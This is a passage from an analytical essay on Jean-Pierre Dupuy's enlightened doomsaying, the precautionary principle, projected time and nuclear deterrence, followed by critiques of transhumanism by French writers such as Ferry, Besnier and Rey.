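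Dupuy's objection is strongest against indefinite life extension. Kurzweil calls death at any age a calamity and a problem to overcome, and Dupuy thinks that people cannot find meaning in something they seek only to eliminate. He quotes a note in which Arendt feared that if science made people immortal, everything anyone had ever thought about death would become laughable. But an end to ageing would not make anyone immortal. If a treatment held everyone's risk of dying at one in two thousand a year, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, half of them would still be dead within about 1,400 years. Every death would result from an accident, a crime or an illness that doctors had failed to treat, and the bereaved could nearly always ask who was to blame. Dupuy predicts something like this when he says that, once nothing is given, everything in the world will reflect what people have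 done or neglected to do.

### The reversal test

Attachment to the given may also be a prejudice in favour of whatever exists. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) call this status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* and cite a survey of electricity customers in California. Two groups of customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of each group preferred what they already had, while fewer than 6 per cent chose what the other group had.

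Under their test, a critic who says that raising the average healthy lifespan from 80 years to 90 would do more harm than good must also say whether lowering it to 70 would be an improvement. If she says no, she believes that 80 is a peak, with worse outcomes on both sides. Very few of the possible lifespans can be peaks, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the current one were, and she needs to explain why it is. Critics can sometimes give such an explanation, as with height. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace their clothes and rebuild their doorways.

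A second version deals with such drawbacks of change. In it, pollution is about to cut healthy lives from 80 years to 70, and a permanent treatment would restore the lost decade. Most people would take it. Years later the pollution clears, and treated people can expect to reach 90. If it seems absurd for them to take up heavy smoking to get back to 80, then 90 is better than 80 even after counting the drawbacks of change, and there was a good case for the treatment before there was any pollution.

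Dupuy could accept the challenge and say that people already control too much. He once worked with the social critic Ivan Illich, who argued that the expansion of medicine was destroying people's ability to cope with pain, illness and death. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the American philosopher Michael Sandel may pass their test in this way, since he thinks parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they do now. This answer is consistent, but Dupuy would have to say which treatments he would give up.

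He could also object that the people who refuse to go back to 80 have already lived with the treatment, which may have changed their values as well as their bodies. But literacy changes people's values too, and few would deny that readers can judge whether learning to read was worth it. A better reply is that he objects to abolishing ageing, not to adding a decade to life. Bostrom and Ord concede that their test is less decisive for very large changes.

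The test applies only to claims about consequences. Although Dupuy dislikes reducing ethics to costs and benefits, his conclusion that self-redesign weakens people's capacity to govern it is such a claim. So one can ask whether people would govern technology better if they understood less about how their bodies and brains work. Dupuy is unlikely to say yes, since he wants scientists to learn more philosophy, not less biology. He could reply that the mechanical picture of human beings is false, as Atlan believes, so giving it up would not mean knowing less. But he would then have to show that it is false, which he cannot do by showing that believing it is dangerous.

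## Catastrophe, precaution and belief in Dupuy

Dupuy's warnings about self-redesign are predictions, and he had learned from the German philosopher Hans Jonas how hard such predictions are. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that modern technology has such large and lasting effects that people have a duty to foresee them before they act. But the same technology starts processes too complex for anyone to foresee. Moral philosophers generally accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. As Dupuy reads him, Jonas had found a duty that people still have even though they cannot fulfil it.

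Dupuy and Grinbaum argue that the usual kinds of ethics don't help much here. A scientist of excellent character can start a disaster, and so can a parliament that follows every proper procedure. People who judge acts by their consequences have to weigh each outcome by its probability, which Jonas thought irresponsible when one outcome is the end of human life. He wanted them to look at the worst case and make sure it never happens. This rule is hard to apply because refusing a technology can also have a terrible worst case, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns coal instead. Dupuy accepted the rule anyway, and developed enlightened doomsaying to explain how people could bring themselves to follow it.

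### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

Governments already had a rule for such cases, the precautionary principle. Under a French law of 1995, named after the environment minister Michel Barnier, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay "effective and proportionate" measures against a risk of grave and irreversible damage to the environment, as long as the cost is acceptable. The principle has been part of the French constitution since 2005. La Fabrique de l'industrie's *Précaution et compétitivité* (2014) reports that opponents of the principle call it hostile to innovation and even to progress.

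Dupuy thinks the precautionary principle is too weak. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he argues that if nobody knows how grave the damage would be, nobody can say which measures are proportionate to it or what cost is acceptable to avoid it. In a preface written while the constitutional text was still a draft, he complained that the text beat all records for conceptual confusion because it contrasted precaution with action against a "certain risk".

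Dupuy's main complaint is about the kind of uncertainty involved. In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separately distinguished risk from uncertainty. A car insurer deals with risk, since its records show how often drivers crash. Uncertainty applies when nothing similar has happened often enough to calculate a frequency. An official French report of 2000 relied on much the same distinction, assigning known risks to prevention and potential ones to precaution.

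But in the 1950s the American statistician Leonard Savage had shown how to do without the distinction. Savage defined probability by a person's choices. If she chooses among bets consistently enough, economists can work out the probability she implicitly gives to any event, even one that has never happened. They can then use these *subjective probabilities* just as an insurer uses accident records. Dupuy concludes that economists trained this way cannot see any real difference between precaution and prevention, and that officials who invoke the precautionary principle usually end up doing cost-benefit analysis.

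Dupuy thinks cost-benefit analysis breaks down near a tipping point. A lake may absorb fertiliser for decades and then fill with algae within a few seasons. While the threshold is far off, the analysis shows nothing to worry about, and once it is close, no benefit would justify crossing it. More research may not help, since scientists sometimes discover that they understood less than they thought. This describes well how people ruin lakes, but the analysis can still take thresholds into account. An analyst who doesn't know where the threshold lies can assign a probability to each of several positions, and then count the added chance of crossing it as a harm of each extra ton of fertiliser.

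Some defenders of precaution reject Dupuy's description of it. The economist Godard (2006), in *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, explains that the principle calls for early action through provisional and proportionate measures. Officials can therefore begin with a guess about what is proportionate and correct it later. In 1999, for example, France suspended the use of the insecticide Gaucho on sunflowers after beekeepers blamed it for the death of their colonies, although scientists were still arguing about whether it was responsible. The European Union did not ban all outdoor use of the active ingredient until 2018. Dupuy's objection still holds where the damage is already irreversible when people first notice it, because correcting the measures cannot undo it.

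The precautionary principle has had less practical effect than either its supporters or its critics suppose. Sainteny (2021), in *Le principe de précaution mérite-t-il tant de défiance ?*, finds that French law defines it narrowly, that legislators and judges rarely apply it, and that people often invoke it for decisions it doesn't cover.

### Odds on a single event

Dupuy and Grinbaum hold that it is a mistake to calculate the probability of a great catastrophe, because each one is a singular event. Most decision theorists would disagree. Bookmakers quote odds on elections, each of which happens only once. One can even check a forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance to each of many unrelated one-off events, because about 70 per cent of them should happen.

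Nobody can run that check on forecasts of the end of civilisation, and the expected toll depends heavily on the probability chosen. If a technology has one chance in ten thousand of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths. If it has one chance in a million, the expected toll is 8,000. Honest experts could easily disagree by that much and have no way of settling it. So subjective probability always gives an answer for a singular catastrophe, but the answer may depend almost entirely on a guess.

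Some decision theorists have tried to treat catastrophes separately. Hammond (2015), in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans*, discusses proposals to give rare events infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. One can share Dupuy's doubts about numbers and still defend precaution. The philosopher Rupert Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, argues that when the harm could be indefinitely bad, precaution is often necessary in its own right and is not a poor substitute for scientific confidence.

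Dupuy also argues that probability cannot capture moral judgement. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, someone who bets on black made the right choice even if a white ball comes out. But when a drunk driver skids across a pedestrian crossing, people judge him far more harshly if he kills a child than if the crossing is empty. Philosophers call this *moral luck*, and Dupuy thinks it applies to humanity's technological choices, which can be condemned or excused only once their outcome is known. Many people would reply that the driver's decision was equally wrong in both cases, and that luck affects only how much harm he has to answer for. If they are right, one can condemn a reckless programme in advance, based on the probability of harm.

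### Knowing without believing

Dupuy thinks that people often fail to act on a coming catastrophe because they cannot believe in it, even when they know it is coming. In his view, the worst fault of the precautionary principle is that its supporters assume people hesitate because they don't know enough.

Dupuy cites the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". When the war came, Bergson was struck by how easily it became part of the ordinary world. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy also cites Primo Levi, a survivor of Auschwitz. Levi wanted to understand why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even when they had reached the camp's railway platform, and he quoted an old German saying: "Things whose existence is not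 morally possible cannot exist."

Philosophers usually say that knowing something requires believing it, so Dupuy must mean belief in a stronger sense. Someone who "knows but does not believe" would answer questions about climate change correctly but plan as though the climate would stay the same. Dupuy and Grinbaum take a possible cause from the English researcher David Fleming, who proposed that communities recognise a danger only to the extent that they think they can do something about it.

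People may also fail to act on forecasts of catastrophe for reasons other than disbelief. The director of a coal company may fully believe the forecasts and keep selling coal because the profits go to his shareholders while most of the damage falls on other people. Governments may believe them too, but each may wait for the others to pay. The director and the governments would still have these incentives if they thought about time differently.

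In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the chemicals they held responsible. The case supports Fleming's idea, because the chemical companies expected to sell substitutes. It also shows that governments can believe in a danger and act in time without regarding the disaster as fixed in advance.

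### Projected time

Dupuy's remedy begins with a story by Günther Anders. Noah is tired of warning people who don't listen, so he puts on mourning clothes and goes into the city. When people ask who has died, he says that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false."

People ordinarily picture time as a tree. The past is a single trunk, the future divides into branches, and what people do now determines which branch they follow. Planners who write scenarios use this picture. In France they call their method *prospective*, a word Gaston Berger coined in the 1950s. Dupuy calls this picture *occurring time*, and he thinks it encourages disbelief in disasters. A disaster on one branch is only a possibility, and it remains one if people avoid it.

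In projected time, the future has no branches. People treat it as fixed and react now to what they expect, and their reactions help to produce it. This is consistent only if the future they produce matches the one they expected. Mathematicians call a value that a process returns unchanged a *fixed point*. Here, a fixed point is an announced future that people bring about by reacting to the announcement.

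Dupuy's favourite example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé in the 1960s. The planners consulted widely and published a picture of the economy attractive enough for people to want it and credible enough for them to act on it. If firms believed the economy would grow by 5 per cent, they built factories for that much growth and so helped to produce it.

A disaster is much harder to announce in this way. Suppose officials announce that a flood will destroy a town. If everyone believes them and builds a perfect dyke, the town survives and the announcement was false. If they announce that the town is safe, nobody builds anything and the flood destroys it, so that announcement was false too. Neither announcement is a fixed point. Dupuy finds the same puzzle in Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report", in which police arrest murderers before they have killed anyone. In *Les paradoxes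 de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy (2020) notes that several cities now have predictive policing. If officers wait where software has forecast a burglary and the burglar stays at home, the forecast looks wrong because acting on it prevented the burglary.

Dupuy's solution is to leave some chance that prevention fails. Officials should announce a disaster terrible and credible enough for people to prevent it, "barring an accident". A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose that officials announce a risk *p*, and that people's precautions bring the actual risk to 0.4 − 0.6*p*, or to zero if that is negative. If officials announce no risk, nobody prepares, and the risk is 40 per cent. If they announce 50 per cent, people prepare so well that the risk falls to 10 per cent. Only an announcement of 25 per cent comes true, because 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25.

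More generally, if the actual risk is *a* − *bp*, the fixed point is *a*/(1 + *b*). The more strongly people react, the larger *b* is and the smaller the fixed point. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 39, it is only 1 per cent. The fixed point never reaches zero, because people who heard that there was no risk would stop taking precautions. But a very low fixed point is also hard to find by trial and error. Suppose officials announce 40 per cent in the first year and then, each year, announce the actual risk from the year before. In the first example, the announced figures are 40, 16, 30 and 22, and they settle near 25. With *b* = 39, they alternate between 40 and zero forever.

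Dupuy would not accept these figures as a model of his own idea. He and Grinbaum insist that the catastrophe must have a "vanishing, but non-zero weight" in the future, and that this weight is neither an objective probability nor related to how often such things happen. Dupuy says that probabilities apply to alternatives, and a fixed future has none. It includes both the disaster and its absence, much as a particle in quantum mechanics can be in two states at once. (In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* he does call the weight a probability, but one that behaves as probabilities do in quantum mechanics.) A sympathetic essay in The Philosophical Salon misreads him by treating the catastrophe itself as his fixed point, which he expressly denies that it can be.

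Either reading of the weight is a problem for Dupuy. If it is a probability, the example works without a new theory of time. If it is not, he needs to explain what makes one weight smaller than another, and he offers no way to measure it.

### Newcomb's problem

Dupuy came to projected time partly through a puzzle about prediction named after the physicist William Newcomb. A player sees two boxes, a transparent one containing a thousand dollars and an opaque one. She may take both or only the opaque one. An extremely reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if he foresaw that she would take it alone, and has otherwise left it empty. The money is already there or it isn't, so it seems she should take both. But players who take both nearly always leave with a thousand dollars, while those who take only the opaque one nearly always leave with a million.

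Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, argue that both choices in Newcomb's problem are rational, on different assumptions. People who take both boxes treat the prediction as fixed, whatever they choose. People who take one box assume that if they had chosen differently, the predictor would have foreseen that too. They think the past would then have been different, though they don't think they can change it. This is how people reason in projected time.

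In *Temps et rationalité*, Dupuy (1994) finds the same reasoning in Max Weber's account of the Protestant ethic. Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save and that nothing they did could alter his decision. They still worked hard, because they saw success in their work as a sign that he had chosen them.

A short game shows how projected time can help people cooperate. Peter can stop at once, leaving himself and Mary with nothing, or he can trust her. If he trusts her, she can either cooperate, and each gets 1, or cheat, and she gets 2 while he loses 1. In standard game theory, Mary will cheat if she gets the chance, since Peter's move is then in the past. Peter foresees this, so he stops. In projected time, Mary reasons that if she were going to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and stopped, and she would never have had a turn. She therefore cooperates, and each gets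 1 instead of nothing.

Fourny and his colleagues prove that there is exactly one solution of this kind in every finite game where players see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between outcomes. No other outcome is better for both players. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) reports that there may be no solution when players choose without seeing each other's moves.

These proofs give doomsaying only limited support. The players must assume they predict one another perfectly, and nobody predicts technology that well. The game also leaves out complacency. Once Peter and Mary both know that she will cooperate, neither has a reason to behave differently, so her cheating can disappear from the future altogether. But people who know they are safe from a flood stop repairing the dyke, which is why Dupuy needs his accident.

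### A police chief and the bomb

Dupuy and Grinbaum found an example of doomsaying in London. In March 2004 the head of the Metropolitan Police, Sir John Stevens, said of terrorism that "there is an inevitability that some sort of attack will get through", and that his job was to make sure it did not happen. They read him as treating the attack as inevitable *in order to* prevent it. But Stevens may only have meant that his officers could probably stop any particular plot but would probably miss one eventually, which makes sense in ordinary time. In July 2005, suicide bombers killed 52 people in London.

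Nuclear deterrence is Dupuy's main example. A government threatens to answer a nuclear attack with a counterattack that would destroy both sides. Once the attack has happened, the counterattack achieves nothing, so the enemy has reason to doubt that it would come. Some strategists replied that no threat is necessary because the weapons frighten everyone merely by existing. As the philosopher David Lewis put it, "You don't tangle with tigers." The strategist Bernard Brodie added that deterrence works well partly because people fear that it may fail. In Dupuy's terms, both sides treat nuclear war as part of the future, and their fear of it keeps it from happening.

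He sees the many near misses of the Cold War the same way. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, thought that the world had survived by luck. Dupuy suggests that these narrow escapes may have protected the world by preventing complacency. Perhaps they did, but each could also have ended in war. Thirty near misses, each with a one in a hundred chance of ending in war, would together carry about a one in four chance of war.

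In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Dupuy (2021) argues that if the future is fixed, there is no real difference between what a country is able to do and what it does. On this view, a government with the means to kill a billion people has, in a manner of speaking, already killed them. Dupuy concludes that deterrence may work but is an abomination. Most people would say that the difference between a threat and a massacre matters enormously to the people threatened, and could take the argument as a reason to reject the idea of a fixed future.

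### Society as a participant

In the same article, Dupuy distinguishes his view from Ellul's. He attributes to Ellul and Ivan Illich the sociological theory that people will inevitably use any tool once it exists. His own claim is about time and applies to everything that happens.

The disagreement extends beyond nuclear weapons. Dupuy and Grinbaum call it "a gross simplification" to suppose that technology develops only according to its own internal logic, which comes close to denying Ellul's autonomy thesis outright. They say that moratoria and bans will have a major effect on research, and that ethics committees would otherwise be pointless. People also act on what they hear about the future of technology, and their actions change that future. Forecasters who leave out this effect wrongly treat society as a mere observer of technological change.

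Dupuy was sometimes closer to Ellul. A year earlier he had called a moratorium on nanotechnology naive. In his 2005 lecture at Innsbruck, he agreed with Anders that any leader in President Truman's position would probably have dropped the atomic bomb, because having it meant using it. He cited the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that American officials never discussed whether to use the bomb because they took its use for granted. Ellul would have called this automatism. Dupuy thus disagrees with Ellul more about whether society can influence technology than about how often it has done so.

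Ellul and Dupuy also give different kinds of warning. Ellul's forecast was conditional, like a doctor's, and described one of several possible futures. Dupuy thinks people find such warnings too easy to ignore.

In practice, Dupuy and Grinbaum recommend that scientists, officials and citizens keep revising a shared picture of the future as part of their ordinary work. They call this *ongoing normative assessment*, where "normative" means that people should keep revising their standards as well as their forecasts. Grinbaum has since written about conversation with language models in *Parole de machines* (2023), and he and Laurynas Adomaitis have proposed extending to such models the checks that biologists apply to research others might misuse. This is ordinary prevention, which can be understood without the concept of projected time. Dupuy's page at Stanford University lists "runaway advanced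 technologies" among the disasters that concern him and gives synthetic biology and human gene editing as examples.

### A useful fiction?

An obvious objection is that if people can prevent a disaster, it was never fixed. Believing that it is fixed may make them more careful, but that only shows that the belief is useful. Godard examines several kinds of catastrophism, including those of Jonas and Dupuy, and concludes that they are not consistent.

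Dupuy's best reply, in his 2020 article, is that a group can adopt a fixed future as a *convention*, as the French planners did. Everyone then treats it as settled while knowing that it depends on what they do. Similarly, students plan their year around the date of an examination, though the university could change it.

However, this reply weakens his answer to disbelief. Dupuy says in the same article that a prophet's trick works better when his listeners don't know about it. In a convention, everyone knows about the trick. Someone who sets her watch five minutes fast to be punctual soon learns to subtract the five minutes, and citizens who have agreed to regard a disaster as inevitable may similarly learn to discount its inevitability. If officials hide the trick instead, they are manipulating the public.

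Pretending can still help. The American psychologist Gary Klein advises teams to imagine, before a project starts, that it has already failed and to write down the reasons. Nobody believes that the project has failed, yet imagining it encourages people to mention problems they would otherwise keep to themselves. The exercise resembles what Noah did in the city, and it requires no theory of time.

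Dupuy's practical advice also appealed to people who had no patience with his metaphysics. The Foresight Institute exists to promote nanotechnology, yet its *Nanotechnology advice from philosopher & physicist surprisingly useful* warmly praised his article with Grinbaum. The writer, who signs as Christine, admits that she skipped to the conclusions and that her eyes glazed over at sentences about projected time. She liked the advice to keep in view both a desirable future and a disaster to be prevented. Her quotation stops just before the passage on the non-zero weight, and the advice makes sense without it.

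### When the disaster does not come

People who keep hearing about disasters that never arrive may stop listening. Jonas thought it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards, because their warnings may have prevented the disaster: "To have been wrong may have been their merit." But people watching from a distance cannot tell a warning that worked from a false alarm.

One can sometimes tell the two apart by looking at what people did. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent enormous sums correcting computers that might misread the date. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and programmers could point to faults they had repaired. But little went wrong in Italy either, which had prepared much less, so the danger was probably smaller than the loudest warnings suggested. The evidence for the warnings about the ozone layer is stronger, because scientists have measured the decline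 of the harmful chemicals in the air since the Montreal agreement and can calculate what would have happened without it.

Dupuy criticizes alarmists, including the French writers who called themselves collapsologists and began in the 2010s to predict the end of industrial society. Yves Cochet, a former environment minister, wrote in 2019 that collapse was certain by 2030, give or take a few years, and that people could change its course only marginally. Dupuy objects that anyone who believes this will give up and so help to bring the collapse about. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who said that people certain of war help to cause it, while people certain of peace grow careless and drift into war. Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, think the dispute is largely a misunderstanding, because the two sides mean different things by "catastrophe".

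Dupuy's remedy is to announce that humanity will escape, and to let the disaster show only faintly, like a watermark. That should tire people less than constant alarm. It also protects the prophet from being proved wrong, because a prediction of escape "barring an accident" is consistent with any outcome. Cochet at least gave a date, so everyone will be able to see by the early 2030s whether he was right, but Dupuy's announcement gives people who have stopped believing in warnings nothing to check.

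## French essays on the transhumanist revolution

In the 2010s several French writers brought the argument about remaking human beings to a wider public than Dupuy's, in short books about embryos, implants, ageing and Google. The best known is Luc Ferry, a philosopher who was education minister from 2002 to 2004. He finds some transhumanist aims admirable and others appalling, and thinks governments can still decide which to allow. Most of the others reject transhumanism altogether, for reasons that come only partly from Ellul or Dupuy.

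### The Chinese embryos of 2015

Ferry (2016) opens *La révolution transhumaniste* with an experiment. He writes that on 18 April 2015, Chinese geneticists set out to "repair" or even "improve" the genomes of 83 human embryos. He adds that, because of Chinese secrecy, no one can know whether the embryos were viable, what ethical limits applied or what the results were.

Most of the answers were in a free scientific paper published on 18 April. A briefing by the Cabinet Office of Japan reproduces the paper's first page, which shows that the journal received the manuscript on 30 March. The experiment was therefore over before the date Ferry gives for its start.

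Liang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes*, used CRISPR on fertilised eggs that clinics throw away because two sperm have entered them. Such eggs may divide for a few days but cannot develop into a child. In CRISPR, a guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. The cell then mends the cut, and if researchers supply a template, it may copy the template into the gap. The team targeted the gene for β-globin, a component of haemoglobin. Mutations in this gene cause β-thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia.

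Scientific American's *Chinese Scientists Genetically Modify Human Embryos* gives the number of embryos as 86, not 83. Of these, 71 survived and the team tested 54. The enzyme had cut the gene in 28 of them, but only four had clearly used the template. Seven others had copied from a similar gene nearby, which introduced unwanted mutations. The enzyme had also cut DNA in the wrong places, and the edited embryos contained different versions of the gene in different cells, so testing one cell before implantation could not have shown what the rest contained. Liang and colleagues concluded that it was too early to use the method on patients.

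The researchers' template differed from the ordinary gene by six "silent" changes, which leave the protein unchanged and served only to mark their work. They were testing a tool for repair, not improvement. Ferry is right that *Science* and *Nature* had rejected the paper, partly on ethical grounds. But he is wrong about France when he says that research of this kind escapes almost all binding regulation. Since 1994 the French civil code has forbidden altering a person's genetic characteristics in order to modify that person's descendants.

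### Repair and enhancement

Ferry calls transhumanism a revolution because it changes the purpose of medicine. Doctors have always tried to return a sick body to its normal state. Transhumanists also want to raise healthy people above that state, which they call enhancement. Ferry says they consider the older model obsolete. The Brazilian philosopher Vilaça (2022), in *Transumanismo*, objects that transhumanists regard curing people as one kind of enhancement and do not want to give it up. Ferry later wrote that the new medicine would be added to the old.

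He concedes that the border is hard to find. Cosmetic surgeons treat people who are not ill, and a vaccine gives a healthy child resistance she did not have. He borrows from transhumanist writers the case of two men 1.45 metres tall, one because of a childhood illness and the other because his parents are short. They suffer equally, so it seems arbitrary to treat only the first.

Ferry's favourite example is an electronic chip for people with retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease that gradually blinds about 40,000 people in France. Surgeons place the chip, made by a German firm, behind the retina, where it turns light into electrical signals for the optic nerve. It treats a disease, but it also makes the patient partly machine. Ferry overstates the results when he says it restores much of a patient's sight. In trials, most patients regained some perception of light, and some could make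 out shapes. Still, he quotes an Englishwoman who felt like a child on Christmas Day after her operation, and it is hard to see why she should have refused the implant.

The chip also complicates Ferry's other distinction, between a biological transhumanism, which would keep people young and healthy for longer, and a "posthumanism" that would merge them with machines or replace them. In *Qu'est-ce que le transhumanisme?*, Ferry (2023) dismisses uploaded minds and conscious machines as delusions that critics use to make the whole movement look ridiculous, yet he lists the joining of humans and machines among the promising methods. So he accepts merging with a device that serves a living person and rejects a device meant to replace that person. This distinction is more sensible than the one he announces.

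By 2023 Ferry had become almost an advocate of transhumanism. He wanted people to live to 130 or 150 in good health, and he described the movement as democratic because it replaces what fate imposes with what people choose. Dupuy holds nearly the opposite view, that the danger lies in the wish to leave nothing given. Ferry compares the change to the replacement of arranged marriages by marriages of love. That comparison works for an adult who takes a drug against ageing, but not for an embryo, because its parents choose for it, as parents once did with marriages.

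### Uber and the clinic

Half of Ferry's book is about companies such as Uber, Airbnb and the French car-sharing firm BlaBlaCar. The American essayist Jeremy Rifkin had predicted that such networks would replace capitalism with a world of sharing and free goods, but Ferry expects harsher competition. Parra Ferreras (2021) gives the example of iTunes in her review of the Spanish translation, *La Revolución Transhumanista*. iTunes sold music by the million without a shop, while local dealers still had to pay for premises and stock.

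Ferry's connection between the platform economy and medicine is political. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'éternité et après*, he finds the same "Anglo-Saxon" ideology in both, that people should do whatever they can do and the state should keep out. Vilaça replies that the platform economy has no intrinsic relation to transhumanism. He is right logically, since a public health service could offer enhancements to everyone. Ferry's point holds better for the companies. Google, which he names repeatedly, founded Calico in 2013 to study ageing. He also fears businesses that have become richer than most states.

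He therefore rejects both unrestricted freedom and prohibition. If people always followed the precautionary principle, he says, nobody could sell aspirin. This objection applies only to an absolute version of the principle, whereas French law requires proportionate measures. He wants regulation decided case by case, but he doesn't propose any particular rules, doubts that states will be strong enough to impose them, and complains that European politicians know almost nothing about technology.

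Ellul would have taken these admissions as proof of his thesis. Ferry had already come close to that thesis in *Apprendre à vivre* (2006), where he borrowed from Heidegger the idea that global competition forces firms to innovate with no purpose beyond survival. But Ferry treats the politicians' ignorance as something they could remedy, and he never concludes that politics is an illusion.

Uber's history in France gives him some support. In 2014 the company launched UberPop, a service in which drivers without a professional licence carried passengers. Parliament tightened the law that autumn, taxi drivers blocked roads the following June, and Uber suspended the service in July 2015. The state did act, but late, and such a delay matters more in medicine because officials cannot remove an altered gene from a family as they can take a driver off the road.

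### Besnier on fatigue with being human

Jean-Michel Besnier, a philosopher at the Sorbonne, published *Demain les posthumains* in 2009, seven years before Ferry's book. He attributes the desire to stop being human to exhaustion. Besnier (2023), in *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain*, combines Anders's idea of Promethean shame with an argument by the sociologist Alain Ehrenberg. In a 1998 book whose title means "the fatigue of being oneself", Ehrenberg argued that depression had replaced guilt as the typical complaint of the age.

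Anders also describes an unease at being irreplaceable. A factory can replace a broken lamp with an identical one, but nobody can replace a person, so each of us is bound to be lost. He told of a dying man who asked whether doctors could preserve him like tinned fruit. Besnier thinks transhumanists make the same request in technical language. They want to abolish birth, suffering, illness, ageing and death, which he says amounts to abolishing human beings. He compares them to the Gnostics, religious sects of the first Christian centuries who believed that a clumsy or malicious god had botched the creation and that knowledge would allow someone to redo it.

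Besnier also borrows Dupuy's description of the engineer who seeks to be surprised by what he makes. He turns Dupuy's claim about a research programme into one about a mood, in which people who have lost confidence in humanity are relieved to give up control. He has no more evidence than Dupuy had that working engineers feel this way.

The diagnosis fits some people. The British cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick, who has had chips implanted in his body, hopes to replace language with direct communication between brains because he blames language for lies and quarrels. Someone who wants to be rid of speech may well be tired of being human. The diagnosis fits Ferry's readers less well. The philosopher André Comte-Sponville, who wrote an approving foreword to Besnier's lecture, had told Ferry that old age and death are not illnesses. But Ferry found that Comte-Sponville, in his own philosophical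 dictionary, asks who would not rather stay young. If nearly everyone would, the wish to slow ageing can be explained without any special pathology.

People who want longer lives out of despair might still be better off with them, so their motive cannot settle the matter. Besnier argues more directly that transhumanists cannot claim to be heirs of the Enlightenment, because its thinkers believed in gradual improvement and transhumanists want a sudden break. This is a fair reply to believers in the singularity, but it does not apply to someone who wants ten more healthy years and then, perhaps, ten more.

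### Rey on promises and dependence

Olivier Rey, a mathematician turned philosopher, believes none of transhumanism's promises. In *Leurre et malheur du transhumanisme* ("Decoy and Misfortune of Transhumanism", 2018) and a 2019 lecture, he asks what these promises accomplish if nobody ever keeps them.

In *L'avenir du transhumanisme*, Rey (2019) argues that Google's willingness to spend money on transhumanist projects does not show that they are realistic, because a project can be good for business even if it never succeeds. Verily, Google's sister company for health, announced in 2017 that it would follow 10,000 volunteers for at least four years, sequence their genomes and have them wear a watch fitted with sensors. Rey expects such work to bring real but modest benefits, but people would live under constant medical surveillance, whereas he thinks being healthy means not having to think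 about one's health. He argues that because the public has lost faith in progress, its promoters have to make larger and larger promises to keep people's consent, and that immortality is the largest they can make.

According to Inf'OGM's *Le transhumanisme dévoile le leurre du Progrès* (2019), Rey finds the same sales talk in the promotion of genetically modified crops. Their defenders said that the technique opened a new era, that farmers had been doing the same thing since the Neolithic, and that nobody can stop progress anyway. The first two claims contradict each other, and the third is meant to end the discussion.

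Rey has not shown that people consent because they dream of immortality. Most people who wear a fitness watch seem to want to count their steps. His argument about dependence is better, and it does not require transhumanist promises to be false. He points out that an athlete may have to take drugs that shorten his life, because winning is his only way out of a poverty that would shorten it more. Bank cards and mobile phones began as conveniences and are now difficult to live without, and the same could happen with implants.

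This dependence has already ended badly for some people with retinal implants. More than 350 people with the same disease as in Ferry's example received the Argus II implant from the Californian company Second Sight. The company stopped making it in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt in 2020, and patients whose implants failed could no longer count on anyone to repair them. The German firm behind Ferry's chip also closed in 2019. The patients had come to depend on a company's finances for their sight, though this does not mean they were wrong to have the operation.

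Rey thinks the same is true of industrial society as a whole. He says transhumanists promise a break with the human condition while assuming that banks will keep lending, mines will keep producing and supply chains will never fail. He expects climate change and shortages to disrupt all of this. He cites Ellul's idea that the sacred has moved from nature to technology, but Ellul feared a system that absorbs every shock, while Rey fears one that may collapse. Rey also attributes technological pressure to rivalry. He thinks China has pursued technology so fiercely because it remembers a century of humiliation by better-armed powers. He advises having technology and knowing how to do without it, and apologises for this advice as "desperately flat".

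He is too dismissive of what biologists can do. Since late 2023 regulators have approved a CRISPR treatment for β-thalassaemia, the disease the 2015 experiment addressed. Doctors edit the patient's own blood stem cells, and most patients in the trials no longer needed transfusions. The treatment also depends heavily on chemotherapy and a specialised hospital, and its American list price is 2.2 million dollars.

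### Le Dévédec on adaptation

The sociologist Nicolas Le Dévédec thinks the usual debate about risks and benefits leaves out politics. In Gènéthique's *Transhumanism refutes the possibility of an authentically human life*, he says that Enlightenment thinkers wanted to improve people's living conditions by political means, whereas transhumanists want to change the people themselves. This objection would hold even if enhancements were safe and everyone could freely choose and afford them. In *La grande adaptation*, Le Dévédec (2019) describes transhumanism as a way of evading politics, an argument he developed in a 2021 book.

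The publisher's description of that book, *Le mythe de l'humain augmenté*, mentions a proposal to make human beings smaller so that they would use fewer resources. Three philosophers, Matthew Liao, Anders Sandberg and Rebecca Roache, put this forward in 2012 as a voluntary measure worth considering. The proposal helps Le Dévédec's case because governments that find it too hard to tax fuel would be leaving the problem to parents, who would have shorter children.

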